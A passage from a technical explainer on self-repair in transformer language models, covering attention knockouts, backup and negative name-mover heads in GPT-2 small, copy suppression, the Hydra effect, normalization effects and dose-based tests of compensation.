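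To test whether the information had a second route, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the vector at the last position, one layer at a time, with the vector from a run that had common English words in place of the trigger. This removed about 95% of the effect at layers 5, 15 and 31. The result at layer 15 is the most informative because the other trigger tokens were intact there and later heads could have read them again, but this did not restore the French output. At layer 31, the last layer, a large reduction is almost guaranteed because the model computes its output from that vector. At layer 5, the replacement also damages the trigger itself, since the last position is the trigger's final token.

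### When a knockout is a cut

A knockout is a complete cut if it stops every later position from reading the source token in every layer, and if the source is not itself the output position, where the residual stream would carry the information to the output without any attention. An experimenter can leave some of these connections open only after showing that they carry nothing relevant. Blocking only the answer position from reading the source was nearly a complete cut in the name-copying experiment, because the surrounding tokens did not hold enough of the name to replace it, but it left the main route open in the experiment with irrelevant images.

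*VLA-Trace* reports experiments on π0.5, a robot model that receives camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Blocking the movement tokens from reading the instruction in all layers did not reduce the success rate on a set of tasks with different goals (96.0% before, 96.5% after). The image tokens could still read the instruction and pass it on.

The experimenters then also blocked attention between the image and instruction tokens, so information from the instruction could reach the output only through formatting tokens, if at all. Success on the same tasks fell to 10.5%. On tasks about spatial relations, however, the model succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% normally. The images probably made the task clear enough for the model to do it without the instruction.

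On a third set of longer tasks, the model succeeded 93.5% of the time normally and 0% of the time when the experimenters blocked only the exchange between images and instruction. When they also hid the instruction from the movement tokens, success rose to 71.5%. Without information from the images, the instruction tokens may have given the movement tokens misleading input, which hiding them would have removed. Because success rose when more information was blocked, the 0% does not show that the model lacked the information it needed for the tasks.

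## Removing the heads that name the right person in GPT-2

An experimenter can delete an entire attention head instead of blocking a connection between two tokens. This removes everything the head moves, between any positions. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) deleted heads in GPT-2 small to find out how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification. The logit difference, which is the score of the right name ("Mary") minus the score of the other name ("John"), averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

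### How GPT-2 small picks the name

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach only chosen later components. If it reaches only the final logits, the result is the head's direct effect. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads, which works roughly as follows:

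1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before. Some attend to the first "John". Others, called induction heads, attend to the token that came after it.
2. Four heads carry this information to the last position, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Three name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

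The name-movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head. On average they give 59% of their attention to the right name. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to it but lower its score. Wang and colleagues call these negative name-movers.

The four heads in step 2 are a bottleneck. Removing them from the circuit reduced its logit difference from about 3.1 to 0.24. But they indicate which name to avoid in two ways, by the name itself and by its position. When the experimenters randomized the name but kept the position, the logit difference was still 2.45.

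### Deleting the name-movers

Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all three name-movers, the heads that write the answer, with its average over sentences with unrelated names. This average preserves the fact that a name comes next but not which name. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

When the path patching was repeated with the name-movers removed, other heads had large direct effects. "Interpretability in the Wild" gives the name "backup name-movers" to the eight with the largest effects that were not already in another group. It describes this cutoff as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name-movers in the intact model, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John".

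Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the deletions using zero ablation and a single sentence template. The intact model's logit difference on that template was 2.57, and the table shows how much the deletions reduced it.

| Heads deleted | Sum of the falls when deleted one at a time | Fall when deleted together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
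| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Deleting either group alone reduces the logit difference by about 0.3, but deleting both reduces it by 1.9 times the sum of the effects of deleting each of the eleven heads separately. This only roughly resembles min(1, a + b), where either input can replace the other, because deleting all eleven heads still leaves about half of the logit difference.

In the intact model, the name-movers contributed 2.52 directly to the logit difference, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. With the name-movers deleted, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The backups made up 1.11 of the lost 2.52, and the other heads made up 1.16. Much of the 1.16 probably came from the negative name-movers.

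### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Copy Suppression* what the negative head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

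To test this account, the researchers kept only the head's attention to the tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' scores. This reduced head reproduced 76.9% of the original head's direct effect on the model's predictions. The head's weights also fit the account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose scores the head lowers most.

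In the names task, the name-movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and suppress it. Without that prediction, they have much less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues replaced what the negative heads receive from the name-movers with values from sentences about other people, the negative heads attended almost equally to the two names. The score of "Mary" therefore recovers partly because the negative heads suppress it less. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 raised the logit difference once the name-movers were removed. That would happen if it now suppressed "John" more than "Mary".

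McDougall and colleagues also compared the direct effect of every later head before and after deleting the name-movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. Backup heads respond to the name-movers' output in the opposite way from the negative heads, attending less to the name it contains. Deleting the name-movers therefore lets the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

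It is still unclear what holds the backup heads back. Most of them changed little when the obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "Mary", was removed from the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that seven of the ten later heads they could test were already counteracting the name-movers in the intact model.

Copy suppression can also hide the importance of a suppressing head. Once head 10.7 has lowered a token's score, head 11.10 suppresses that token less. If an experimenter deletes head 10.7, head 11.10 suppresses the token more strongly and makes up for part of the loss.

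Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. But McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so at least this kind of self-repair doesn't need dropout.

### Searching for backups

Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking at direct effects on two names they had chosen in advance. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, needs no right answer. It starts from a set S of heads already known to matter, the primary set, which here contains the three name-movers. For every other head u, it measures the effect of deleting u twice:

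δ(u) = z(intact) − z(u deleted)

δ(u | S) = z(S deleted) − z(S and u deleted)

Here z is the full list of logits, one for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

score(u) = size of δ(u | S) − size of δ(u)

A head whose deletion has the same effect with and without S scores zero, however large that effect is. A backup head should score high, because deleting it has little effect until S is removed.

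The size of a list of logit changes v is its variance, weighted by the intact model's probabilities p and averaged over prompts:

size of v = average of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so this measure scores it as zero. The measure also gives little weight to changes to tokens that the model would almost never choose. Scoring the 141 candidate heads takes 283 passes over the prompts, not counting the intact run.

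### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to the usual importance scores. Their construction, reduced to a single number, is a model whose output is

q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is deleted. The backup has activation b = 1. Another head, n, also has activation 1 but appears nowhere in the formula.

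In the intact model q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Deleting b or n doesn't change the output, and the output's rate of change with respect to each is zero. A score computed only from a head's activation, this rate of change and the effect of deleting the head therefore can't distinguish b from n. With the primary set deleted, the output equals b, so deleting b reduces it from 1 to 0, while deleting n still has no effect.

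The proof does not rule out finding backups in the intact model by other means, such as looking at what they attend to. Real backups are also somewhat active in the intact model, where they contribute 0.57 to the logit difference.

### Breaking the effect into interactions

A second proof shows what the comparison measures. For two heads s and u, the interaction is the effect of deleting both beyond the sum of their separate effects:

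I(s, u) = δ(s, u) − δ(s) − δ(u)

The effect of deleting u after s is δ(s, u) − δ(s), which equals δ(u) + I(s, u). The interaction I(s, u) is therefore the amount by which deleting s changes the effect of deleting u. For min(1, a + b) with both inputs at 1, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which is also the effect of deleting b after a.

With two heads s and t in the primary set, there is also a three-way term:

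δ(u | s, t) = δ(u) + I(s, u) + I(t, u) + I(s, t, u)

The three-way term can account for the whole effect. In min(1, a + b + c) with every input at 1, deleting any one or two inputs has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Deleting all three lowers the output from 1 to 0. An experimenter who tested only pairs would miss this effect, but would find all of it by deleting a and b together and then testing c.

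Gong and colleagues prove that, for a primary set of any size, the change in u's effect is the sum of every interaction that involves u and at least one deleted head. The method measures only this sum, so interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that interactions between components also distort activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activation with its activation on another input. In the same GPT-2 circuit, patching made components whose importance depends on other components look either irrelevant or more important than they were.

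### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 remaining heads and used ROC-AUC to measure how highly the eight backups ranked. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| What the ranking uses | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of deletion in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
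| Effect of deletion after removing the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Similarity to the name-movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name in the intact model | 0.96 |
| Growth in direct effect on the logit difference | 0.971 |
| Ratio of the two deletion effects instead of their difference | 0.984 |

The comparison between the two conditions matters more than the exact formula. The difference in a gradient-based score between the same two conditions reached 0.938. Counting only pairwise interactions gave 0.927, so higher-order interactions added little here.

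The table also shows that backups can be found without deleting anything. Looking for heads that attend to the right name works slightly better than conditional co-ablation, but a researcher must already know what a backup for this task should attend to. Looking for heads that are active when the name-movers are active works nearly as well and doesn't require that knowledge.

The AUC of 0.941 is a rough estimate because only eight of the 141 heads are backups. The top eight heads in the ranking included four of the eight backups, and the top twenty included about six.

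The test is also somewhat circular, since Wang and colleagues identified the backups by deleting the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to build another reference set of five heads that attended to the right name and tended to copy names but contributed little to the output. Three were among the original eight. Conditional co-ablation identified this set with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single deletions.

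The search for backups depends on which heads are deleted, and a disturbance of similar size elsewhere does not expose the same backups. To test this, the experimenters chose, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and overall change to the output. When the search started from these sets, the average AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

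### Whether the chosen heads do the repair

A head's effect may grow after a deletion even if the head contributes little to the recovery. Gong and colleagues measured this contribution by deleting the name-movers and fixing other heads at their original outputs, so that those heads could not respond to the deletion. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57 when they fixed the eight known backups, 0.90 when they fixed the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation, and 0.27 when they fixed eight random heads.

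Fixing the eight heads whose activity most resembled the name-movers' lowered it by 1.97, which is most of what remained. One possible reason is that this group includes a negative name-mover, which keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength when its output is fixed.

Gong and colleagues argue that a larger loss does not mean a closer match to the backups. They deleted each group along with the name-movers and measured how far the logit difference was from its value when the real backups were deleted instead. The average gap was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.79 for the heads with similar activity, and 1.24 for random heads, so conditional co-ablation did modestly better than chance.

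They also tested whether the chosen heads fill a gap in the circuit. Wang and colleagues had shown that a circuit's performance with nothing deleted is a poor guide to whether it has gaps, because a smaller circuit without backup or negative name-movers performed the task about as well as their full circuit. They therefore also required a circuit to respond to deletions as the whole model does. Their own 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which an algorithm searched for deletions that affected the circuit and the model differently. The largest discrepancy it found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

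Gong and colleagues measure a circuit's incompleteness by deleting one set of heads, the name-movers, from the circuit and from the whole model, then comparing how far the logit difference falls in each. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation. It was 0.50 when random heads were added instead, and 0.30 for the documented circuit with its known backups.

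Adding the eight heads that had the largest effects after the name-movers were removed gave the smallest gap, 0.18, although only one of the eight was a known backup. A circuit can therefore show roughly the right average reaction even when most of its heads are the wrong ones.

### Other tasks and models

No other model has a documented set of backup heads, so the tests outside this circuit are less direct. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues started from four primary sets and used three forms of prompt for each. They compared each head's score with how much the output fell when that head could not respond to the deletion. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

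They then tested eight other models with 160 million to about 8 billion parameters, including versions of Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Each model read a sequence of random tokens twice and had to predict the second copy. The primary set was the model's four strongest induction heads, and they used each method to choose ten more heads to delete.

In all eight models, deleting the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as deleting ten random heads. The average was 6.7 times, slightly below the 6.9 averaged by the best gradient-based method. The simpler method of deleting the next ten induction heads did more damage than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models.

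These results are weak evidence that the method found backups, because removing any heads that matter for the task should do more damage than removing random ones. In Gong and colleagues' own test on the names task, none of the eight heads favoured by the best gradient-based score was a known backup. Yet deleting them along with the name-movers left GPT-2 small with 18% accuracy, far below the 71% that remained without the real backups.

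### What the method needs and what it misses

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set of heads to start from. The set can be incomplete, since one name-mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but it should contain few unrelated heads. Adding one unrelated head to the three name-movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

Finding the primary set can be the hard part. If two heads are interchangeable, deleting heads one at a time doesn't show where to begin. Wang and colleagues could begin with the name-movers because those heads had large direct effects.

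The score also ranks negative heads low, even though their weaker opposition is part of the repair. Suppose deleting a negative head changes some output by 2 in the intact model but by only 0.5 once the name-movers are gone. With squared changes, its score is 0.25 − 4 = −3.75, near the bottom of the list. In McDougall and colleagues' measurements, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

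Some heads may become important only after the first backups are also removed. A researcher can look for them by adding the backups to the primary set and repeating the search, but can't tell from the score when the search is complete.

The main experiments also covered only attention heads. Gong and colleagues' formula applies to MLPs too, and they ran it on groups of MLP neurons as a check, but they had no known backups among those neurons to test it against. Redundancy among MLPs seems likely. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the task after they removed any single MLP except the first. When they removed all the MLPs after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means the wrong name had the higher logit.

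## Deleting heads and layers on ordinary text

The names task uses one narrow kind of sentence, so GPT-2's behaviour on it could be a special case. Before anyone described a backup name-mover, researchers had deleted heads on more varied text, mostly hoping to make models smaller and faster.

### What pruning shows

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the output of one head at a time in a model that translates English into French. Of the 96 heads in the layers that process the English sentence, only eight made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and in four of those cases the quality improved.

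Deleting many heads at once did more damage than deleting one. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads without noticeable damage, and about 40% of the heads in BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond those points performance dropped sharply, so many of the heads that could be removed individually could not all be removed together. Some may have held copies of the same information. Others may have made contributions that were too small to detect individually but added up. The pruning results fit both explanations.

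Deleting heads harmed the translation model most where information had no alternative route. Its French half receives information about the English sentence only through one set of attention layers. Removing more than 60% of the heads in that set ruined the translations, whereas in the other two sets, translations were still reasonable after 80% of the heads were removed.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more. They switched off 38 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence in an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations. But they kept training the layers containing these heads while switching heads off, and the surviving heads changed their functions. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well.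 So ten heads are enough for a model that has had time to adapt, but the other 38 may still have carried useful information in the original model.

Whole layers can look dispensable too. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely affected how well a transformer predicted text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy.

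This robustness doesn't require any repair. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), layers in the second half of a model have little influence on what later layers compute, so deleting one leaves the later computations mostly unchanged. An average over many tokens can also hide a large effect on a few. To find out whether later components react, an experimenter has to measure their outputs before and after the deletion.

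### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues deleted whole layers from a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model in DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact rather than ordinary text. For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token minus the average logit across the vocabulary.

They measured an attention layer's direct effect by converting its output at the last position into logits with the model's final matrix. They measured its total effect by replacing that output with the layer's output on 15 other prompts, one at a time, and rerunning the rest of the model. On most prompts and in most layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect.

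To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct effect of every later layer after each deletion. When they deleted attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. The deletion affected only the last position, so layer 20 could still read any information about the fact at earlier positions.

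In the intact model, late MLP layers lowered the logit of the leading token. They lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised that logit was deleted.

The researchers then added up the changes in all later layers' direct effects for every prompt and deleted layer. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss. If one of these layers had directly added 2 to the logit, deleting it would lower the logit by about 0.6.

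Compensation followed the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where the relation explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how consistently the two moved together, not how much of the loss the model recovered. Nearly all of the compensation there came from MLPs that suppressed the leading token less. Attention layers contributed more after deletions earlier in the network, so the image of new heads growing fits those deletions better than the one at layer 23.

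We can learn little from the comparison about the earliest layers. They had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they influence the model's output mainly through later layers.

### Single heads on a million tokens

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from factual prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and a million tokens from The Pile, the collection of text that its developers had trained it on. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the token that actually came next. They define self-repair as

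self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and its replacement output adds nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Averaged over all tokens, deleting a head often lowered the right token's logit by less than the head's direct effect. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so for their closer measurements Rushing and Nanda kept the 2% of tokens on which a given head's direct effect was highest. On these tokens, they found self-repair in many later heads of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. This selection may favour repair, because where one head strongly supports the right token, other components probably do too.

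The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. In plots of 5,000 tokens for single heads in Pythia-410M, later components sometimes barely compensated for deleting a head and sometimes compensated so much that the correct token's logit rose. On other tokens, deleting the same head lowered the logit by more than the head's direct effect, probably because later components had depended on the head. For some heads, the size of the fall had no clear relation to the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues saw fairly regular compensation for some layers on factual prompts, but that regularity does not hold for single heads on ordinary text.

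### Repair by normalization

Some of the repair appeared even after deletions in the last layer. Pythia's attention heads and MLPs work in parallel within each layer, so a head in the last layer has no other head or MLP after it. After that layer, the model only normalizes the residual stream, dividing it by a number proportional to its length, and converts the result into logits with the final matrix. If deleting a head shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream becomes larger.

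Suppose the residual stream has 7 units in the direction of the right answer, 3 of them from the head to be deleted, and 7 units in a perpendicular direction. Its length is √(7² + 7²) = 9.90, so the answer part after normalization is 7 / 9.90 = 0.707. Deleting the head leaves 4 units towards the answer and shortens the stream to √(4² + 7²) = 8.06, so the answer part falls to 4 / 8.06 = 0.496, a loss of 0.211. If the length had stayed at 9.90, the answer part would have fallen to 4 / 9.90 = 0.404, a loss of 0.303. Normalization therefore makes the loss about 30% smaller, even though no other component changes its output.

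Rushing and Nanda derived the general formula. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the deletion,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Subtracting the change in direct effect gives the repair:

repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit + change in direct effect)

The second bracket is the support that remains for the answer after the deletion. In the example, S/S′ is 1.228, and 0.228 × 0.404 gives the 0.092 that came back. If the head had supplied all 7 units, nothing would have come back.

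In real models, the ratio is usually much closer to 1, but the logits are larger. A ratio of 1.02 widens a 10-logit gap between two tokens by 0.2. For comparison, Rushing and Nanda regard a head's direct effect as large once it exceeds about 1.

This kind of repair restores no information. Apart from any constant offsets, normalization multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it cannot change which token ranks first. If a deletion puts a wrong token ahead, normalization widens its lead.

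The replacement value matters here too. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, S was larger than S′ on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it. Suppose there are 7 units towards the answer and 7 elsewhere, and the head writes 1 of the first 7 and 4 of the second. Deleting the head leaves 6 and 3, which raises the normalized answer part from 0.707 to 0.894, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the head had opposed the answer.

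Rushing and Nanda found that normalization made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers of several models. The match with the worked example is a coincidence, and they treat the figure as only a rough indication. The share varied so much between tokens that they set values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100% before averaging. The resulting average could reflect moderate recovery on most tokens, or full recovery on three tokens in ten and none on the rest.

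### Neurons that stop opposing

The second mechanism that Rushing and Nanda identified refines the earlier finding about MLPs. Some neurons write in the opposite direction to a signal from an earlier component, and do so less when that signal disappears. Rushing and Nanda call the opposition "erasure" and its weakening "anti-erasure".

They deleted a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. For each of the tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most, they picked out the neuron that had repaired the most. This neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the deletion. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only the layer's total would have hidden the neuron's opposite effect.

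A few neurons could account for much of the compensation for a deleted head. When one head in Llama-7B was deleted, the top neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated most varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

Selecting the neurons that changed most exaggerates their importance. In the last MLP layers that Rushing and Nanda examined, roughly 40% of the neurons changed noticeably. Some raised the correct token's logit and others lowered it, and many of these changes cancelled out. The repair from the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the repair from the whole layer. In Llama-7B, only the highest-ranked neuron was a counterweight on average, so the other neurons that contributed strongly to the repair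 must have worked in some other way.

### MLPs that respond to blocked attention

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, blocked attention instead of deleting a component and found that the MLPs compensated. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three items, such as cities in a country or songs by an artist. At every step, the intact models raise the scores of all three answers and then lower the scores of those they have already given.

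Yan and Jia blocked the last token's attention to itself in every layer. In the intact models, this attention raises the three answers' scores in the final layers. When it was blocked, late MLPs raised all three scores more than before, and raised the score of the answer due at that step the most.

Blocking attention to the subject instead made the MLPs promote the answers less. This difference makes sense because blocking self-attention removed a processing step but left the information in the token's residual stream, whereas blocking attention to the subject removed information that the MLPs needed.

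These measurements cover only what the MLPs wrote, so they don't establish how much of the answer's final score was recovered. Normalization may also account for some of the increase. If the residual stream had a smaller norm at the end of the blocked run, normalization would have given the same MLP output more weight.

### Repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided the repair exactly among its three sources for the names task, where a logit difference has a clear meaning. They deleted the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in GPT-2 XL and found 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by heads that lower the name's score, 0.51 from changes in all other heads and MLPs, and 0.14 from normalization.

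Recovery varied across six Pythia models after deletions that removed the same direct contribution, 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters recovered about 0.55 logits and ended slightly better than before, while the model with 12 billion recovered only about 0.12. The small model recovered more partly because it had more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large model.

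The large model still had heads that reduced the damage. In a second comparison, with about 0.85 logits removed, the net response of its other attention heads was only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held a selected group of those heads at their original outputs, the damage grew by 0.30 logits. Opposing changes elsewhere may have cancelled much of this reduction.

Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers were more robust to deletions, which may be compatible with this result. A single layer is a smaller part of a deep model, so deleting it may do less damage, whereas Gupta and colleagues matched the amount of damage across models. Gupta and colleagues' result comes from one templated task, and repair on ordinary text might change differently with model size.

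### Why training might produce repair

Some of this behaviour develops during training. Michel and colleagues pruned heads from a small translation model at different stages of training. In the first two passes through the data, its performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep at least 85% of the translation score. Further training can also strengthen repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the repair of one of GPT-2's name-movers, head 9.9, grew steadily with more training on the names task, then changed abruptly.

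It is less clear why training has this effect. Ordinary training never deletes a head, so it does not directly reward a model for performing well after a deletion.

Dropout would provide such a reward, and Wang and colleagues suspected that it produced the backup name-movers. But DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout or any method that skips layers at random, and the model still showed the Hydra effect, so dropout is not necessary for it. Dropout might still make repair stronger. Testing this would require comparing models that differ only in dropout.

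McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may involve a "natural dropout". If a weight update occasionally breaks a component, a network that can compensate for the loss will perform better over the next training steps. They did not test this conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a running guess at the next token that each layer refines. Several heads in different layers could then do the same job, with the first head's output signaling that the job is done. Deleting that head would also remove the signal, so a later head would do the job.

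Some of their evidence fits the hypothesis. When they gave the backup name-movers the stream that the name-movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal and that something in the intervening layers normally suppresses the backups. They also added a head's own output to its input. Some heads then wrote less, as expected if a head responds to whether its output is already present, but others wrote more. Heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to be repaired at all, so the hypothesis can explain only part of what a transformer does.

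Alternatively, repair may be a side effect of corrections that models learn to make during normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of different layers on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, with nothing deleted. In five of seven model families, the outputs of neighbouring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. If two such output vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

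The opposition depended directly on the earlier layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled that output in the next layer's input, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the removed output's direction instead, mainly in early layers. In OLMo 7B, which has public versions from throughout its training, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

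This is good evidence that training produces counterweights even when nothing is deleted during training. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this. Correction between neighbouring layers can't explain every case of repair, because GPT-2 repairs itself in the names task but lacks the pattern. Microsoft's Phi models also lack it. Patrawala and colleagues think dropout may be the reason, since both families use it. If so, dropout discourages one source of repair, whereas the usual suspicion is that it encourages repair.

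Gupta and colleagues propose a more specific purpose for suppression, which may have developed to trim an excessive lead of the right name over the wrong one. In the four smaller Pythia models, this lead rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. Their proposal would explain why smaller models have more suppression to release. Across training checkpoints of four models, suppression broadly rose and fell with the excess lead. Gupta and colleagues did not intervene during training, so one need not have caused the other, and the size of the excess depends on how they convert the intermediate layers into logits.

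Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is a response that already operates before any deletion. Normalization fits that description because it rescales the residual stream in every run and needs no training to do it. The backup name-movers fit it less well, because they mostly don't copy the name in the intact model and start copying it when the name-movers are deleted.

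## Does the network repair itself? A test on true and false statements

A component that supports the answer more after a deletion may have been inactive until the deletion activated it, or it may have already been opposing the deleted signal and now has less to oppose. The terms "self-repair" and "backup" suggest the first explanation. A deletion can't distinguish the two, because it gives only two measurements, with and without the signal, and both explanations predict the same increase.

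Rushing and Nanda found opposing neurons, but still thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that opposition already present in the intact model is the single explanation. To test this, they changed a signal in steps instead of deleting it.

### Putting a signal on a scale

The test used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model read a statement such as "Beats Music is owned by Apple" and had to say whether it was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in its final part, which in this example would name another company. For each model, the researchers kept the 478 to 598 pairs in which it judged both statements correctly. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus the average logit of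 the wrong verdict's tokens.

In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, reliably supported the right verdict on both kinds of statement. Giving the core its activations from the partner statement lowered the margin by 53% to 57%, which they describe as the core's share of the total effect. But this swap removes the core's support for the right verdict and also makes the core support the wrong one. Swapping every activation in the model would turn a margin of 8 into −8, a fall of 200%. By that standard, the core carries a little over a quarter of what distinguishes the two statements. With only the core swapped, the average margin still favoured the right verdict in all four models.

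The dose measures how much of the core's signal remains. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement, and m the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, setting the activation to 6 is a dose of +1, which leaves the neuron unchanged. Setting it to 4 is a dose of 0, which makes the activation the same for both statements, and setting it to 2 is a dose of −1, which inverts the signal.

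The researchers then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict at a given dose. A unit here is a single neuron or a single direction in which a head or MLP writes. The measurement has two steps:

1. Set the core to the chosen dose, both on the statement and on its partner.
2. Replace the unit's activation on the statement with its activation on the partner, and record how far the margin falls.

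This fall is the unit's contribution, E. If the margin rises instead, E is negative, and the unit was pushing the output away from the correct verdict. E is a total effect because it includes any response by later layers to the replacement. Most earlier studies of self-repair measured direct effects, and Ahmad and colleagues say this is why those studies found compensation only in late layers.

### A fixed rule that looks like repair

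For doses between +1 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues propose a simple law:

E = own + slope × dose

At dose 0, the core has the same activation on both statements, so anything the unit still contributes (its "own" part) must come from other sources. The slope measures how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through the unit, and in which direction.

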